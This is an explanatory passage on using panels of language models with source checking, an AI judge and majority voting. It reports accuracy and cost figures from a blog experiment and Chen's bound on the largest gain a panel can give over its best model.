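Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), a November blog post, tested source checking with five small models running on one laptop-class chip. Each model wrote a search query, received five passages from Wikipedia or research abstracts, and gave an answer with up to three citations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then read each answer alongside a cited passage and judged whether the passage supported it, contradicted it or did neither. A fixed rule started with the most common answer and switched only if a cited passage supported a different one.

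On 1,000 questions, a plain majority vote was right 77.1% of the time and the source-checking rule 85.0%. All of the gain came from 526 questions on which some models were right and others wrong. On those, the rule corrected 91 of the majority's errors and replaced 12 right answers with wrong ones. Part of the gain may come from tie-breaking, which was random for the majority vote and followed a fixed order for the rule.

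Most of the corrections depended on the cited passages, since 76 of the 91 disappeared when the experimenters removed the passages or substituted unrelated ones. But this kind of check establishes only that a source supports an answer. The answer could still be wrong if the source is wrong, for example if it called Sydney the capital of Australia.

Because of the 12 new errors, the rule failed a safety test that Grainulation had set in advance. It made wrong 3.2% of the majority's 376 right answers on the disputed questions, and allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%, above the 5% limit. A revised rule, which kept the majority's answer whenever a source supported it, passed the test with five new models, correcting 73 errors and introducing three. However, the experimenters designed the revision after seeing the first results and tested it on the same questions,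 so it still needs a test on new ones.

A simpler method did better. Given the same answers and passages, Sonnet chose a right answer on 93.9% of the 526 disputed questions, compared with 86.5% for the rule. It also cost less, at about $0.014 per question against $0.021 for the separate checks. Leaving out the cost of the original answers, which both methods need, an extra right answer cost about 14 cents with source checks and 6 cents with Sonnet as judge:

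$$\frac{0.021}{0.865-0.715}=\$0.14,\qquad \frac{0.014}{0.939-0.715}=\$0.06.$$

The 71.5% in both formulas is the plain majority's accuracy on these questions. Both prices are far below the $1 in the earlier example, but the post doesn't compare either method with having Sonnet search and answer alone. If Sonnet did nearly as well that way, the five small models would be contributing little.

Separate checks can save money because they can be reused. Grainulation saved every answer and check, then reran the decisions with one model removed at a time. The 3,510 reruns took 23 seconds and needed no new model calls. Removing a model changed the chosen answer 9.4% of the time, so the choice of panel still mattered after the sources had been checked. Trying a new instruction with Sonnet as judge would mean paying for every judgment again.

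### Testing whether a panel can pay

Chen proposes a way to reject an unprofitable panel before building one. It requires one set of questions with known answers and every candidate model's answers to them. One counts the questions that all the models get wrong and takes the lower end of the confidence interval for the all-wrong rate, $\beta_{\text{low}}$. If the best model's accuracy is $a_{\text{best}}$, the largest gain still plausible is

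$$g_{\max}=1-\beta_{\text{low}}-a_{\text{best}}.$$

The limit applies to any method that returns one of the models' answers, for the reason given in the discussion of the all-wrong rate. Using the lower end of the interval favors the panel.

Among Chen's 67 models, the best answered 83.6% of 330 MATH-500 problems correctly. The 95% interval for the share of problems that every model gets wrong starts at 3.0%. The largest plausible gain in accuracy over the best model is therefore $1-0.030-0.836=0.134$, and a four-model panel drawn from this pool can't exceed it. If the panel adds 3 cents to the cost of each question, each extra right answer costs at least $0.03/0.134=\$0.22$. Someone who loses less than 22 cents from an error can reject the panel without testing any voting rule.

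The best model's accuracy is also uncertain. It scored 83.6% on 330 problems, but its true accuracy could be about 79%. That would raise the largest plausible gain to 18 points and lower the minimum price to 17 cents. Chen allows for this by replacing $a_{\text{best}}$ with its lower confidence limit.

Failing the test is reason to reject a panel, but passing it isn't enough to recommend one. On multiple-choice GPQA questions, the all-wrong rate was zero and the best model was right 84.6% of the time, so the formula allows a gain of up to 15 points. A vote may still be no more accurate than the best model.

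Chen describes the test as free, which is true once the graded answers exist. Collecting answers from 67 models to 330 questions takes 22,110 calls, which cost $221 at one cent each. With four models and 300 questions, the calls would cost $12, but writing a reliable answer key would probably cost much more.

A more direct test is to run the vote on the same answers and compare it with the best model. Suppose the vote corrects the best model on 15 of the 300 questions and overrules a right answer on 6. The gain is 9 questions, or 3 points, which at 3 extra cents per question again comes to $1 per extra right answer. That estimate depends on only 21 changed answers. If the vote and the best model were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 8% of the time. A buyer who expects to ask millions of questions should therefore grade more than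 300 first.
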